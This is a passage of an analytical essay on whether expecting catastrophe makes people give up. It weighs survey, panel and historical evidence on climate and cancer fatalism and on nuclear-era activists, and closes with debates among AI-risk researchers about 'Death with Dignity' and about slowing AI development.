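| People under 35 in 27 countries, 2021 (Ipsos) | It is too late to fix climate change | 20% |
| American adults, 2025 (YouGov) | Climate change is likely to cause human extinction | about 25% |
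| Canadians aged 16–25 (blogTO) | Humanity is doomed | 48% |

Age is unlikely to explain all of the fourfold difference, though young Canadians may well be gloomier than their parents. The wording also matters, because the lower figures come from questions about whether people can still do something and the higher ones from questions about what will happen. "Doomed" is also vague. A student who agrees that humanity is doomed may mean that nothing can save it, that a great many people will suffer, or only that she feels awful about the news.

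The format of a question probably affects the answers too. YouGov offered several views and asked people which came closest to their own. People who see only one gloomy statement can express worry only by agreeing with it.

Fatalism is also rare when people answer in their own words. In April 2013, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked Americans who accepted global warming what made them doubt that anyone could reduce it. Only 6% of those who answered wrote that it was too late. A quarter wrote that other people didn't care enough or wouldn't change, and 18% blamed greed or money. Most of these doubts were about people's willingness to act rather than their ability.

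About one in ten North American adults therefore seems to be a fatalist in the strict sense. Citing the 48% or the 56% as the share of young people who have given up probably overstates that share several times over.

### How fatalists differ from everyone else

The broadest evidence that fatalists do less comes from Mayer and Smith's *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), which used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it. As critics of doomism would expect, people who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay, and the belief also weakened the link between seeing a danger and acting on it.

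Mayer and Smith's study has the advantage of measuring fatalism about the climate in particular, not as a general outlook on life. But they measured behaviour with one simple indicator, because specific actions such as installing solar panels are unaffordable or unavailable in some countries. This indicator can't distinguish someone who has sold her car from someone who has started recycling. In a sample of 50,000, even a very small difference can also be statistically significant, so statistical significance doesn't show how much less fatalists do.

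Mayer and Smith write that fatalism "reduces" the response to climate change. Ben Page, then about to become chief executive of Ipsos, went further when he presented its 2021 poll. He said that if people become fatalistic, "they simply will not act". Both are causal claims, but neither a comparison of people's answers at one time nor an opinion poll can establish cause and effect.

In a second, more detailed survey in December 2013, the Yale and George Mason researchers asked 1,310 Americans how much they agreed with 21 reasons for hope or doubt about the climate. They grouped the answers into four beliefs, two of which were kinds of doubt. Constructive doubt is the belief that people could do enough about a threat, combined with doubt that they will. Fatalistic doubt is the belief that they can do nothing about it.

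The participants also rated six climate policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and said how likely they were to take 14 political actions, such as signing a petition, if someone they liked and respected asked them to. The table shows how each belief predicted their answers when the researchers held the other three constant:

| Belief | Example | Policy support | Political intentions |
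|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | −0.25 | −0.29 |

The numbers are standardised coefficients, which express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. People who scored one standard deviation higher on fatalistic doubt scored a quarter of a standard deviation lower on policy support. On the survey's four-point scale, that is about a sixth of a point (0.25 × 0.66). The difference is noticeable but modest, and it wouldn't usually turn a supporter into an opponent.

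Constructive doubt was associated with slightly more policy support and stronger political intentions. The link between hope and political intentions was also stronger among people with more of this doubt. This makes sense because a person who is sure that others will solve the problem has less reason to write to a politician than one who thinks they could solve it but probably won't.

The researchers also measured response efficacy by asking whether one individual's actions make any difference. Adding this measure to the four beliefs explained only another 0.4% of the variation in policy support and 1.4% in political intentions. People can believe that their own emissions barely matter and still want a law that covers everyone's.

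### Fatalism or denial?

These results are weaker evidence against doomism than they would be if the fatalism scale measured only doomism. One of its four items is the statement that it is already too late, and another is that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". A doomer might agree with the second statement, but so might someone who thinks the warming is a natural cycle, and she would oppose a carbon tax because she doesn't think carbon is to blame.

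People who scored high on fatalistic doubt also tended to score high on false hope, the belief that there is no need to worry because nature or technology will deal with the problem. The researchers describe a strong positive correlation of 0.64, although their table prints it as −0.64. Their other figures show that the positive sign is right. The correlation between false hope and policy support should equal false hope's own coefficient plus each other belief's coefficient multiplied by its correlation with false hope. With the positive sign, that gives

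−0.25 + (−0.25 × 0.64) + (0.20 × −0.01) + (0.14 × −0.20) = −0.44,

which is the correlation they report. With the negative sign, the sum would be −0.12.

Even 0.64 probably understates how closely the two beliefs are related, because short questionnaires measure beliefs imprecisely and this weakens correlations. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, which were 0.76 and 0.67:

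0.64 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.67) ≈ 0.90.

A correlation of 0.90 would mean that the scales measure almost the same thing. Doomers think there is reason to worry, so the overlap suggests that many people with high fatalism scores were relaxed and thought the matter was out of human hands, rather than alarmed and discouraged.

The researchers excluded people who were very or extremely sure that global warming was not happening, but kept people with milder doubts. They also held false hope constant when calculating the coefficient for fatalistic doubt. This removes some of the effect of denial, but not all of it, because both scales are imprecise and the fatalism scale includes the item about Mother Nature. Comparing people who agreed only that it was too late with everyone else would be more useful.

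Even people who say it is "too late" may not all be in despair. In the April survey, conservatives were more likely than liberals to give this as their reason for doubt, but only about 28 people gave it, so the difference is weak evidence. Still, American conservatives are generally less worried about climate change, and some may find "it's too late" a convenient reason to oppose policies they already dislike.

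The meta-analysis *Hopium or empowering hope?* found that people who were hopeful about specific actions were reliably more engaged with climate change, while people whose hope rested on denying the problem were less engaged. Hope about climate change in general was only weakly linked to engagement. Hopeful and hopeless people can both be inactive because they don't think there is much of a problem for people to solve.

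### Pessimists who want more action

Denial is much less likely to confound survey results among people who are worried about the climate. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 American adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 69% expected that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects, up from 51% in 2022. Yet 87% of Democrats said the federal government was doing too little.

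These groups must overlap a great deal. Even if every Democrat who didn't think the government was doing too little was also a pessimist, the share who expected failure and also wanted more done would be at least

69% + 87% − 100% = 56%.

So at least four-fifths of the pessimists wanted the government to do more. They also thought it could. Among Democrats who saw climate change harming the country, 80% said the federal government could do a lot about it. Most of the pessimism Pew found is therefore closer to constructive doubt than to fatalism.

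The Trump administration had withdrawn from climate agreements and weakened limits on emissions, which gave Democrats a reason both to expect failure and to say the government was doing too little, so we can't conclude that pessimism made them want more action. But if losing confidence in the outcome usually made people lose interest in policy, an 18-point rise in pessimism should have lowered the share of Democrats who thought the government was doing too little. Instead, that share was slightly higher than under the Biden administration.

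In a survey of young Americans led by the clinical psychologist Eric Lewandowski, more than three in five felt anxious, powerless or angry about climate change, and respondents of all political leanings wanted more government action (Salon, 2024).

In early 2013, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They found that 24% put the chance of human extinction within a hundred years, from any cause, at 50% or more. Of these people, 60% agreed that the outlook is so bleak that people must concentrate on themselves and their loved ones, compared with 44% of the others. This difference looks like evidence of resignation.

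But 77% of the people who thought extinction at least as likely as not also agreed that humanity must transform its way of life to create a better future, compared with 78% of everyone else. At least 37% of the first group must have agreed with both statements. People who expect the worst apparently focus on their families but still think society should change, at least when they answer a questionnaire.

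The largest difference was on religion. Among those who expected extinction, 58% believed in a final conflict between good and evil, compared with 29% of other respondents. Some of those who expected extinction may have had the Apocalypse in mind, or may have tended to agree with dramatic statements. The survey is therefore a poor guide to people who reach a high estimate from evidence about technology or the climate. Randle and Eckersley also asked what people thought should happen, not what they did, so respondents could agree that humanity must change its way of life without committing to any action.

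One analysis looked at feelings instead of forecasts, testing which of ten emotions predicted the climate views of the 418 British participants in the 63-country message trial. People who felt more fear supported climate policy more (a coefficient of 0.20), and people who felt more dread supported it less (−0.24). One possible interpretation, similar to what the researchers suggest, is that fear motivates people until it becomes so intense that they give up.

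The evidence for that is thin. Participants rated how they felt at that moment, not how they felt about the climate, and they did so at the end of the survey, after most had received an experimental message. Fear and dread are also nearly the same emotion, and a statistical model can easily give such similar predictors opposite signs by chance. Together, the ten emotions explained about 5% of the differences in policy support. Helplessness, the feeling closest to fatalism, did not predict policy support, and none of the ten reliably predicted how many trees people planted.

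### The comparison with cancer

Health researchers have studied fatalism for longer, and they can ask about actions that clearly benefit the person who takes them. *Fatalistic Beliefs about Cancer Prevention and Three Prevention Behaviors* (Niederdeppe and Levy, 2007) used data from telephone interviews with 6,369 Americans in 2003. People with fatalistic beliefs about preventing cancer were less likely to exercise weekly, avoid smoking or eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, even after adjustment for social background.

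Here too, how fatalistic people appeared depended on the question. 71.5% agreed that there were so many recommendations about preventing cancer that it was hard to know which to follow, and 47.1% agreed that almost everything seems to cause cancer, but only 27.0% agreed that people can do little to lower their chances of getting it. Plenty of people who think prevention works would agree with the first statement, because it is a complaint about confusing advice.

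A smoker who thinks cancer is unavoidable loses a strong personal reason to stop, but people have little personal reason to cut their emissions in the first place. So even if the link between fatalism and behaviour in cancer research is causal, it may not hold for climate change.

The link between fatalism and inaction may not be causal. In *Deconstructing Fatalism*, Drew and Schoenberg (2011) used long fieldwork and interviews to study how rural women made decisions about cancer in Appalachia, a poor mountain region of the eastern United States. The women often talked fatalistically, but this didn't necessarily reflect a firm belief. Fatalistic talk was an accepted way of speaking about their poor access to health services, little privacy and tradition of looking after themselves. A woman who says that cancer is in God's hands may also be avoiding care because the clinic is two hours away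 and the staff know her family.

If so, a nearer clinic might help her much more than an encouraging leaflet would. The same may be true of a tenant who says it is too late to worry about the climate. He can't insulate a house he doesn't own, there is no bus to his job, and he may find it easier to tell an interviewer "it's too late" than "I can't afford it".

Fatalism may also be a reaction to poor health, as Franklin and colleagues suggested after finding that it was more strongly related to chronic illness than to people's use of health care. Depression could link fatalism to inactivity even if neither caused the other, by making it harder to exercise and easier to believe that nothing helps. In a recent American study of 5,959 people, *Helpful or harmful?*, the odds of screening positive for depression were 1.69 times as high among those who thought preventing cancer was impossible as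 among those who disagreed.

In *Fate and the clinic*, Perfetti reviews the dispute over whether fatalism is a separate cause of health behaviour, and calls for research that separates culture from practical circumstances more carefully. Climate researchers have a similar task, made harder because the fatalists they study may not believe in climate change.

### Which comes first?

Inaction may also cause fatalism. A householder near a river who doesn't feel like filling sandbags might decide that they are useless so that he doesn't have to admit to himself that he is lazy. A survey would then find that fatalists hadn't put out sandbags, and a careless researcher would conclude that fatalism caused the inaction.

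The Yale and George Mason researchers suspected that people used false hope to rationalise inaction, and said the same might be true of fatalistic doubt. Even the person concerned can find it hard to know whether the belief or the inaction came first. Causation may also run both ways, with an excuse gradually becoming a sincere belief that prevents later action.

Even if the whole association were causal, the effect on national opinion would probably be small. Suppose doomism lowered doomers' support for a carbon tax by 20 percentage points. If 12% of the public are doomers, it would lower support across the country by

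0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points.

That could decide a close referendum, but it would explain little of the world's failure to cut emissions. Doomism could do more damage if it is concentrated among people who would otherwise campaign, and the figure for Bluesky users is weak evidence that it is. Losing a few hundred organisers can greatly weaken a movement while barely changing the results of a national survey.

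Researchers need to survey the same people several times to find out which comes first. The most relevant study so far, *When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025), surveyed 871 people in February, May and August 2020, after Australia's "black summer" bushfires. It measured their despair about climate politics, their well-being and their intention to take part in collective action.

The researchers used a model that separates a person's usual level of despair from her ups and downs. This is important because people who are generally more despairing may differ from others in many ways, such as how closely they follow the news. The model asks instead whether a person who is more despairing than usual in one wave is then less committed than usual in the next. In simplified form, with every quantity measured as a departure from the person's own usual level:

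later action = *a* × earlier action + *b* × earlier despair + error.

If despair makes people give up, *b* should be negative. The researchers expected this but found little sign of it. Instead, despair appeared to follow from collective action and from poor well-being. Campaigners who work hard and see nothing change may become sadder.

The study is the best evidence against the idea that despair simply leads to resignation, but it measured intentions, covered only six months, and spanned the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed what kinds of protest were possible. Despair is also a feeling, so someone can despair of the government without believing that catastrophe is certain.

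In *We despair*, a doctoral thesis on racial inequality and climate change, Bird (2023) found, after adjusting for anger, that despair was associated with more collective action, both conventional and radical. She had expected the association with conventional action to be negative. In her account, despair arises in committed people who think a situation is both unjust and very hard to change. The association is therefore probably due in part to despairing people caring more about the cause.

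Studies of fatalism tend to overstate how demoralising it is, because they count as fatalists some people who never cared much about the climate. Studies of despair leave such people out and may have the opposite bias, making hopelessness look more energising than it is. A fair comparison would take two people who were equally worried about the climate last year, only one of whom now thinks it is too late, and see what each does next.

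Despair may also cause harm slowly. Bird found that it was associated with stress and burnout, and burnout includes withdrawing from a cause as well as exhaustion. A campaigner might therefore work harder than ever during a six-month study and leave the movement the year after. In two experiments, Bird tried to weaken despair's link to stress and burnout by asking people to imagine a better future, think through concrete steps towards climate justice, or do both. Each exercise alone had mixed effects, and combining them did not help.

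Other panel studies address related questions. *Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?*, a thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, followed 700 Australians and New Zealanders through five monthly surveys and concluded that climate anxiety was unlikely to increase or deter environmental action. *Longitudinal relations between belief in climate change and environmental efficacy* used two yearly waves of a survey of 13,918 New Zealanders and found partial support for the idea that belief in climate change and belief in the value of personal action each predict the other a year later. If the finding holds, people who stop believing that they can help may become less sure that climate change is real, rather than accepting it as unstoppable.

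A more direct test should be possible with existing data. The UK Household Longitudinal Study, also called Understanding Society, has surveyed people in tens of thousands of British homes over many years, and has asked whether they think climate change is "beyond control" and it is too late to do anything about it. Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio used answers from 34,318 participants to study how climate beliefs and psychological distress affect each other. They found mixed links between distress and the belief that climate change is inevitable, but did not look at action.

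Another analysis of the survey, *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, combined the "too late" question with eight others, including one about whether people exaggerate the environmental crisis. That is reasonable for a general measure of environmental attitudes, but it mixes doomers with deniers again. If researchers kept the question separate, they could see whether people let their green habits lapse before or after deciding that it is too late.

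## People who expected nuclear or climate catastrophe and acted

Most people reached by national surveys do little about a threat, however likely they think it is. In the early 1980s, when many Americans feared war with the Soviet Union, psychologists also studied a small minority who did a great deal, some by campaigning to prevent a nuclear war and others by building shelters and storing food.

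### Antinuclear activists and survivalists

Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983) compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepare to live through a disaster, and with other people. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, drew on their results for a review of more than 50 studies. Her picture of the three groups is roughly this:

| | Most people | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
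|---|---|---|---|
| Is nuclear war likely? | Fairly unlikely within ten years | More likely than most people think | More likely than most people think |
| Can citizens prevent it? | No | Yes | No |
| Would they survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they worry about it? | Seldom | Often more than most people | Little |
| What do they do? | Almost nothing | Write to politicians, give money, protest | Build shelters, store food, plan evacuations |

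Activists and survivalists both thought war relatively likely, so its perceived likelihood can't explain why one person joined a protest and another dug a shelter. Activists believed that citizens working together could prevent a war but that nobody would live through one, while survivalists believed that people could live through a war but that citizens couldn't prevent it.

Survivalists were therefore fatalists about the war itself. They held historical forces responsible for it, while activists blamed governments and thought citizens had a duty to stop them. But survivalists still prepared for it. In Reason's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982), a survivalist writer who had studied a government handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons concluded that "an informed and prepared family" was almost certain to survive in the long term. This person would have counted as resigned in a survey that covered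 only petitions and donations.

The findings on likelihood are less secure than those on prevention. Fiske notes that some other studies did not find that activists or survivalists rated war as more likely. But many studies linked antinuclear activism to a sense of political efficacy, meaning confidence in one's own political ability and the belief that political action works. In one, people were more likely to intend to take part if they thought nuclear war was both terrible and likely, and also if they thought political action could help. This supports the view that pessimism and hard work are compatible, as long as the pessimist thinks the work might succeed.

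It doesn't establish whether activism or the belief that citizens have influence came first. A person may join a campaign because she already believes this, or come to believe it after a few years of meeting senators. Activists also had more friends and relatives who approved of what they were doing, which could have made them more confident and given them people to protest with.

### Why most people did nothing

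Fiske was more puzzled by everyone else. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and those in Tyler and McGraw's Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske points out that a doctor who gave people similar odds of dying from cancer would upset them badly. But most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and they didn't write letters, join organisations or sign petitions.

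In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a review for fellow psychologists, Fiske concluded that people who acted seemed to differ from the rest in how far they believed they could influence politics and in how much the issue was on their minds. Most people do almost nothing political apart from voting, so she didn't find it surprising that they did little about nuclear weapons. They also doubted that they could make a difference, and she allowed that they might be right. If one citizen can't change foreign policy, it isn't irrational to get on with one's life. Some psychiatrists thought the public was suppressing its terror, but Fiske thought they might be assuming that everyone else felt as they did, since many were campaigners themselves.

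Resignation is a poor description of this mass inaction. Most people had never started campaigning, so they had nothing to give up, and on balance they thought war unlikely. Many didn't think about it, and that seems to be true again now. Lytle and Karl, in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that most do not think about the risk of a nuclear attack. Campaigners may therefore blame despair for low attendance at a meeting when people just weren't thinking about the subject.

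People also supported a remedy even when they felt they could do little about the threat. About 77% of Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides. Climate surveys show the same pattern.

In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war, and dozens of researchers measured its effects. After the broadcast, people were more pessimistic about the chance of surviving and rebuilding. One study found that they also felt more hopeless, whether or not they had watched. More than a dozen studies found no effect on people's policy preferences. If hopelessness undermines support for policy, support for arms control should have fallen, and with 77% in favour of a freeze, it could have fallen a long way. Some viewers called an antinuclear telephone line or contacted campaign groups, mostly for information, but the White House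 did not receive a surge of letters.

The film is a useful test of alarm, though many of the studies were unpublished conference papers. It is a weaker test of fatalism because it showed that a war would be terrible, not that it was unavoidable, and it did not change people's sense of political efficacy. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, describes an experiment in which frightening people increased activism among women and decreased it among men, which suggests that the average effect of fear may hide opposite responses.

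A few researchers tried to separate fatalists from people who were merely worried. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, describes a 1986 analysis by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of surveys of American high-school seniors. They found that what other researchers called nuclear anxiety was two things, concern (frequent worry about war) and despair (the expectation of annihilation), which had different patterns of answers. Fiske also reports preliminary work by Hamilton and colleagues that divided people by their stance towards the threat. Those they called hedonists thought the prospect of war justified enjoying themselves now. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

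Both groups had accepted the threat but drew opposite conclusions from it. Their responses, along with those of the activists and survivalists, suggest that a person who expects the worst may keep trying to prevent it, prepare for what comes after, or withdraw into private life. An altruistic fatalist who spends her weekends at a soup kitchen has given up on preventing nuclear war, but calling her apathetic would be unfair.

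Psychologists have done little to follow up these comparisons. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched for research published since the end of the Cold War and found 256 suitable articles. They saw renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community, and only some evidence that the field was moving beyond one-off studies.

### Marching without hope

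Some climate activists keep trying to prevent disaster without much hope of success. Grecni and colleagues (2014) interviewed dozens of people at a climate march and asked what gave them hope that global warming could be reduced. Some had a ready answer, such as a new policy. Others said they had no hope and were marching out of duty. Still others had arrived without hope but found it when they saw how many people at the march felt as they did.

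The people who marched out of duty are direct evidence that people can act without hope. They may still have thought the march could do some good, so they were not necessarily fatalists. Their reasons resemble those of the engineer who refuses on principle to build a dangerous system, though marching is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

Some people found hope at the march. If acting gives people hope, then a survey that finds activists more hopeful than everyone else doesn't show that hope made them activists. Their experience also suggests that marching is an easy way to relieve despair, at least briefly. The interviewers did not find out how long the feeling lasted.

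### Deep Adaptation and its critics

Jem Bendell goes further than the marchers did and claims that accepting collapse can itself move people to act. In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) told readers to expect society to collapse within their lifetimes. He was then a professor of sustainability leadership, writing for people who advised companies on the environment. Reviewers for an academic journal asked for major changes, and one asked him not to dishearten readers. He published the paper through his own institute instead, and people downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year.

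Bendell wrote that he had chosen to interpret the evidence as indicating "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". He is therefore a fatalist about collapse, but not about everything that might follow. His programme has four parts. Resilience means keeping what people most value, and relinquishment means giving up what would make matters worse, such as houses on a vulnerable coast. Restoration means recovering older ways of living, such as seasonal diets, and reconciliation means making peace with one another and with death. The programme does not include cutting emissions. However, in a reply published by openDemocracy, he quoted his original paper as saying that such work was "more critical than ever".

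He argued that environmentalists who warned against spreading hopelessness had offered no evidence about its effects, a fair complaint about some of them. Many people had told him that it couldn't be too late, because if it were, they wouldn't find the energy to go on. He recognized that their need for hope wasn't evidence that there was still time. He also thought despair could be a useful stage, as it is for some people who receive a terminal diagnosis and then change how they live.

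His own evidence was thin, however. He reported that his mature students did not become apathetic or depressed when he invited them to consider collapse inevitable, and that they became more creative and less concerned with conforming. But these students had chosen his course, he taught the idea in a supportive group, and he judged their reactions himself. Elsewhere in the paper he lists depression, nihilism and apathy among the possible responses to expecting human extinction, and admits that the thought of it can make him "lose interest in planning for the future".

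The better evidence for Bendell's claim comes from Extinction Rebellion, whose members blocked roads and deliberately risked arrest. Bendell wrote a chapter for the movement's handbook and spoke at its events. When a New York Times article suggested that expecting collapse reduces activism, he pointed in *Facts on Deep Adaptation* (2020) to press reports of his paper's influence on the new wave of radical protest. The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation good science?* also says that anticipating collapse has led activists to take action they might not have taken before. His supporters could be expected to say this, so it means more that Nicholas and colleagues, who wanted the movement to disown the paper, acknowledged that some members regarded it as an integral part of their motivation.

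Their main objection was that the paper is wrong. Bendell had relied on a prediction that ice-free Arctic summers would soon add warming equal to half of what human carbon dioxide had caused. Nicholas and colleagues cite research that puts the extra warming at about 0.15°C. He had also suggested that Arctic methane might be escaping human control, but they put emissions from permafrost and the seabed at 2 to 10 million tons a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels. In the 2020 revision, Bendell wrote that the paper did not prove collapse was inevitable, and that its inevitability was his personal conclusion.

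Nicholas and colleagues also argued that the belief demotivates people, citing Mayer and Smith's international survey, which can't establish cause and effect. They granted that the paper has the opposite effect on some readers, who are relieved that somebody has finally described the world as they see it. They further argued that if collapse were inevitable, it would make no sense to rebel against governments that were about to fall. But a rebel might hope to delay the collapse or make it less severe. They themselves say that there are degrees of collapse and that it always makes sense to keep fighting, which rather weakens their argument.

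A stronger worry is that acceptance moves people from prevention to preparation. According to Nicholas and colleagues, a Facebook group for followers of Deep Adaptation discouraged any discussion of how to limit climate change. Bendell made a similar shift in his own career when he stopped researching corporate sustainability and turned to local currencies and community development. He also urged local governments to help neighbours plan how to share goods and services during a collapse. He remained active, but if collapse is preventable and thousands of capable people make the same change, the effort to prevent it loses their help just as it would if they did nothing.

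Expecting collapse can also make people reckless, which is a different failing from paralysis. In 2019 a small group from Extinction Rebellion disrupted the London Underground at Canning Town against the wishes of the wider movement. One of them reportedly justified it with Guy McPherson's predictions of imminent extinction. Nicholas and colleagues use the episode to argue, perhaps rightly, that people who think the end is near stop planning for the long term.

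Each side has accused the other of denial. McIntosh (2020), in *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate*, argues that alarmism can be a form of denial, just as dismissing climate science can. Bendell thinks that environmentalists who sign petitions and stop flying are keeping busy to avoid facing the truth. Neither diagnosis helps much in predicting what people will do, since by these accounts someone in denial might campaign tirelessly or do nothing.

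### Scientists who expect the worst

Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they know the evidence well and most did not enter the field through a protest movement. In 2024 the Guardian journalist Damian Carrington contacted senior authors of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. Common Dreams reported that 383 of 843 replied, and that 77% of those expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100. Almost half expected at least 3°C, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024).

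More than half of the authors did not reply, and the gloomiest may have been the keenest to answer. But even if every silent author expected less warming, the pessimists would still be

(0.77 × 383) ÷ 843 ≈ 35%

of everyone contacted. Many of those who replied were in distress. One of them, Ruth Cerezo-Mota, told Carrington (2024) that it was sometimes "almost impossible not to feel hopeless and broken".

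These are forecasts of what will happen, and they leave open what could happen. A separate survey of 211 of the panel's authors came closer to covering both. Lejtenyi (2024), in *Climate experts surveyed for views on future warming*, reports that most thought the world might reach net-zero emissions by 2100, removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits. Most also expected more than 2°C of warming unless countries made a more sustained effort. This is close to the constructive doubt described in national surveys, so the scientists are poor examples of doomers, even though some feel hopeless.

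These scientists keep working, which is modest evidence that such feelings need not stop people from acting. But scientists have salaries, students and mortgages, and a person can go on publishing for years after she stops believing that anyone will listen. Her research may also help people prepare for a hotter world even if it no longer helps to prevent one.

### The people missing from these studies

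Expecting catastrophe doesn't always lead to inaction, and a single marcher without hope is enough to show this. But Mann and other critics of doomism need only claim that it often does, and interviews with marchers can't disprove that, because people who gave up don't go on marches.

Suppose 10,000 people in a city are worried about the climate and 2,000 of them have no hope. If a tenth of the hopeful march but only a twentieth of the hopeless do, there will be 800 hopeful marchers and 100 hopeless ones. An interviewer would find that one marcher in nine had no hope and might report that despair doesn't stop people from marching, although it halved turnout among the hopeless. If despair made no difference, one marcher in five would be hopeless. To tell these cases apart, the interviewer would also have to ask people who stayed home whether they had hope.

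The nuclear studies included people who did not take part in activism, which makes them more informative than the march interviews or Bendell's examples. They offer critics of doomism some support. Fiske reports that antinuclear activists were sometimes less hopeless than other people. This could be because despair kept some people from taking part, but it could also be because campaigning made the activists less hopeless.

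Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask everyone who joins a climate group whether they think catastrophe is likely and whether anyone can prevent it, then track them for several years, including those who leave. If fatalism causes resignation, members who come to believe that nobody can prevent catastrophe should be more likely to leave afterwards than equally worried members who don't. Asking only people who have already left would be less reliable, because those who quit out of boredom or after a quarrel may say they lost hope, which sounds more dignified.

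The researchers would also need to find out why people left and what they did next. Some will have had a baby or moved to another city. Others will have burned out, which Bird's work on despair suggests can happen to committed people who still believe in the cause. Somebody who leaves to organise flood relief has moved from prevention to preparation, and an AI researcher who resigns to campaign may be trying harder than before to prevent a disaster. Critics of doomism have in mind only those who withdrew because they thought nothing would help.

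## How people with high estimates of AI doom have argued and behaved

### Dying with dignity

Some of the people most worried about AI have argued publicly about whether to give up. The best-known text is "Death with Dignity", which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 1 April 2022. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked for years on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. According to MIRI, Nate Soares, now its president, wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed.

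Yudkowsky wrote that nobody was going to solve the problem in time and that survival was "unattainable". He granted that people find it hard to keep working when their best efforts might double the chance of survival from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. He therefore proposed that they do the same work with a different goal, one they could achieve even if everyone died. The goal was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log-odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

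A short summary by another writer, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, explains why this might help. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of succeeding often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. Few people manage to change that habit of mind, so changing the goal may be easier.

Despite his title, Yudkowsky rejected resignation. He imagined a reader asking whether dignity meant accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, and answered "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the log-odds of survival. He also allowed that he might be wrong about something fundamental, in which case people who had kept working would be better placed to take advantage of it. He was not quite a doomer in the strict sense, because he thought effort changed the odds even though survival was extremely unlikely.

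Yudkowsky was at least as worried about people who respond to despair by fooling themselves. Someone with a clever scheme may decide to act as if it will work because they think everyone will die otherwise. He objected that people rarely do this only once. If a researcher makes three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and she may overlook anything that would help in the other 99.2% of cases.

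Some readers weren't sure how seriously to take the post because of its date and a closing exchange about whether it was an April Fools' joke. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and the last answer were jokes but the pessimism was not. One reader felt that adopting the goal amounted to giving up, whatever the odds. Another cried over the post and asked for advice on coping with it. A third had assumed that experts had the problem under control, and decided to work on alignment after learning that they didn't.

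Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found his slogan depressing, and pointed out that an internet search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He suggested "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she should work out which draws could save her, however unlikely, and play so that she wins if one comes up. Ladish thought people who can't see any outs for humanity should spend their time looking for some.

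Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly believes she has found the only way might do something reckless to bring it about. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo. This is only partly reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

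Ladish also had some evidence that doom talk can discourage people who are trying to help. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky hurt their motivation by constantly saying every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know how large it was. The complaint was about response efficacy, not the chance of disaster. A researcher can hold a high p(doom) for years, but it is harder to keep working after hearing repeatedly that the work is useless.

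### The belief that nobody can stop AI

In 2022 Yudkowsky assumed that somebody would build dangerous AI. He wrote that if the more careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. In December of that year, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued against that assumption in "Let's think about slowing down AI", criticizing the fatalistic belief that AI will arrive whatever anyone does.

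Grace mocked people who spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence and then called it delusional to try to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She thought many of them had never seriously considered trying. She pointed out that people have held back plenty of valuable technologies, including human cloning, genetically modified food and nuclear power.

She also questioned the comparison with an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side has reason to hurry because the winner gains power over the loser. But there is little point in winning if the first country to build a superintelligence is likely to lose control of it, and its people to die along with everyone else. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to slow down. The strength of that reason depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much safer it would become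 if the leader took more time.

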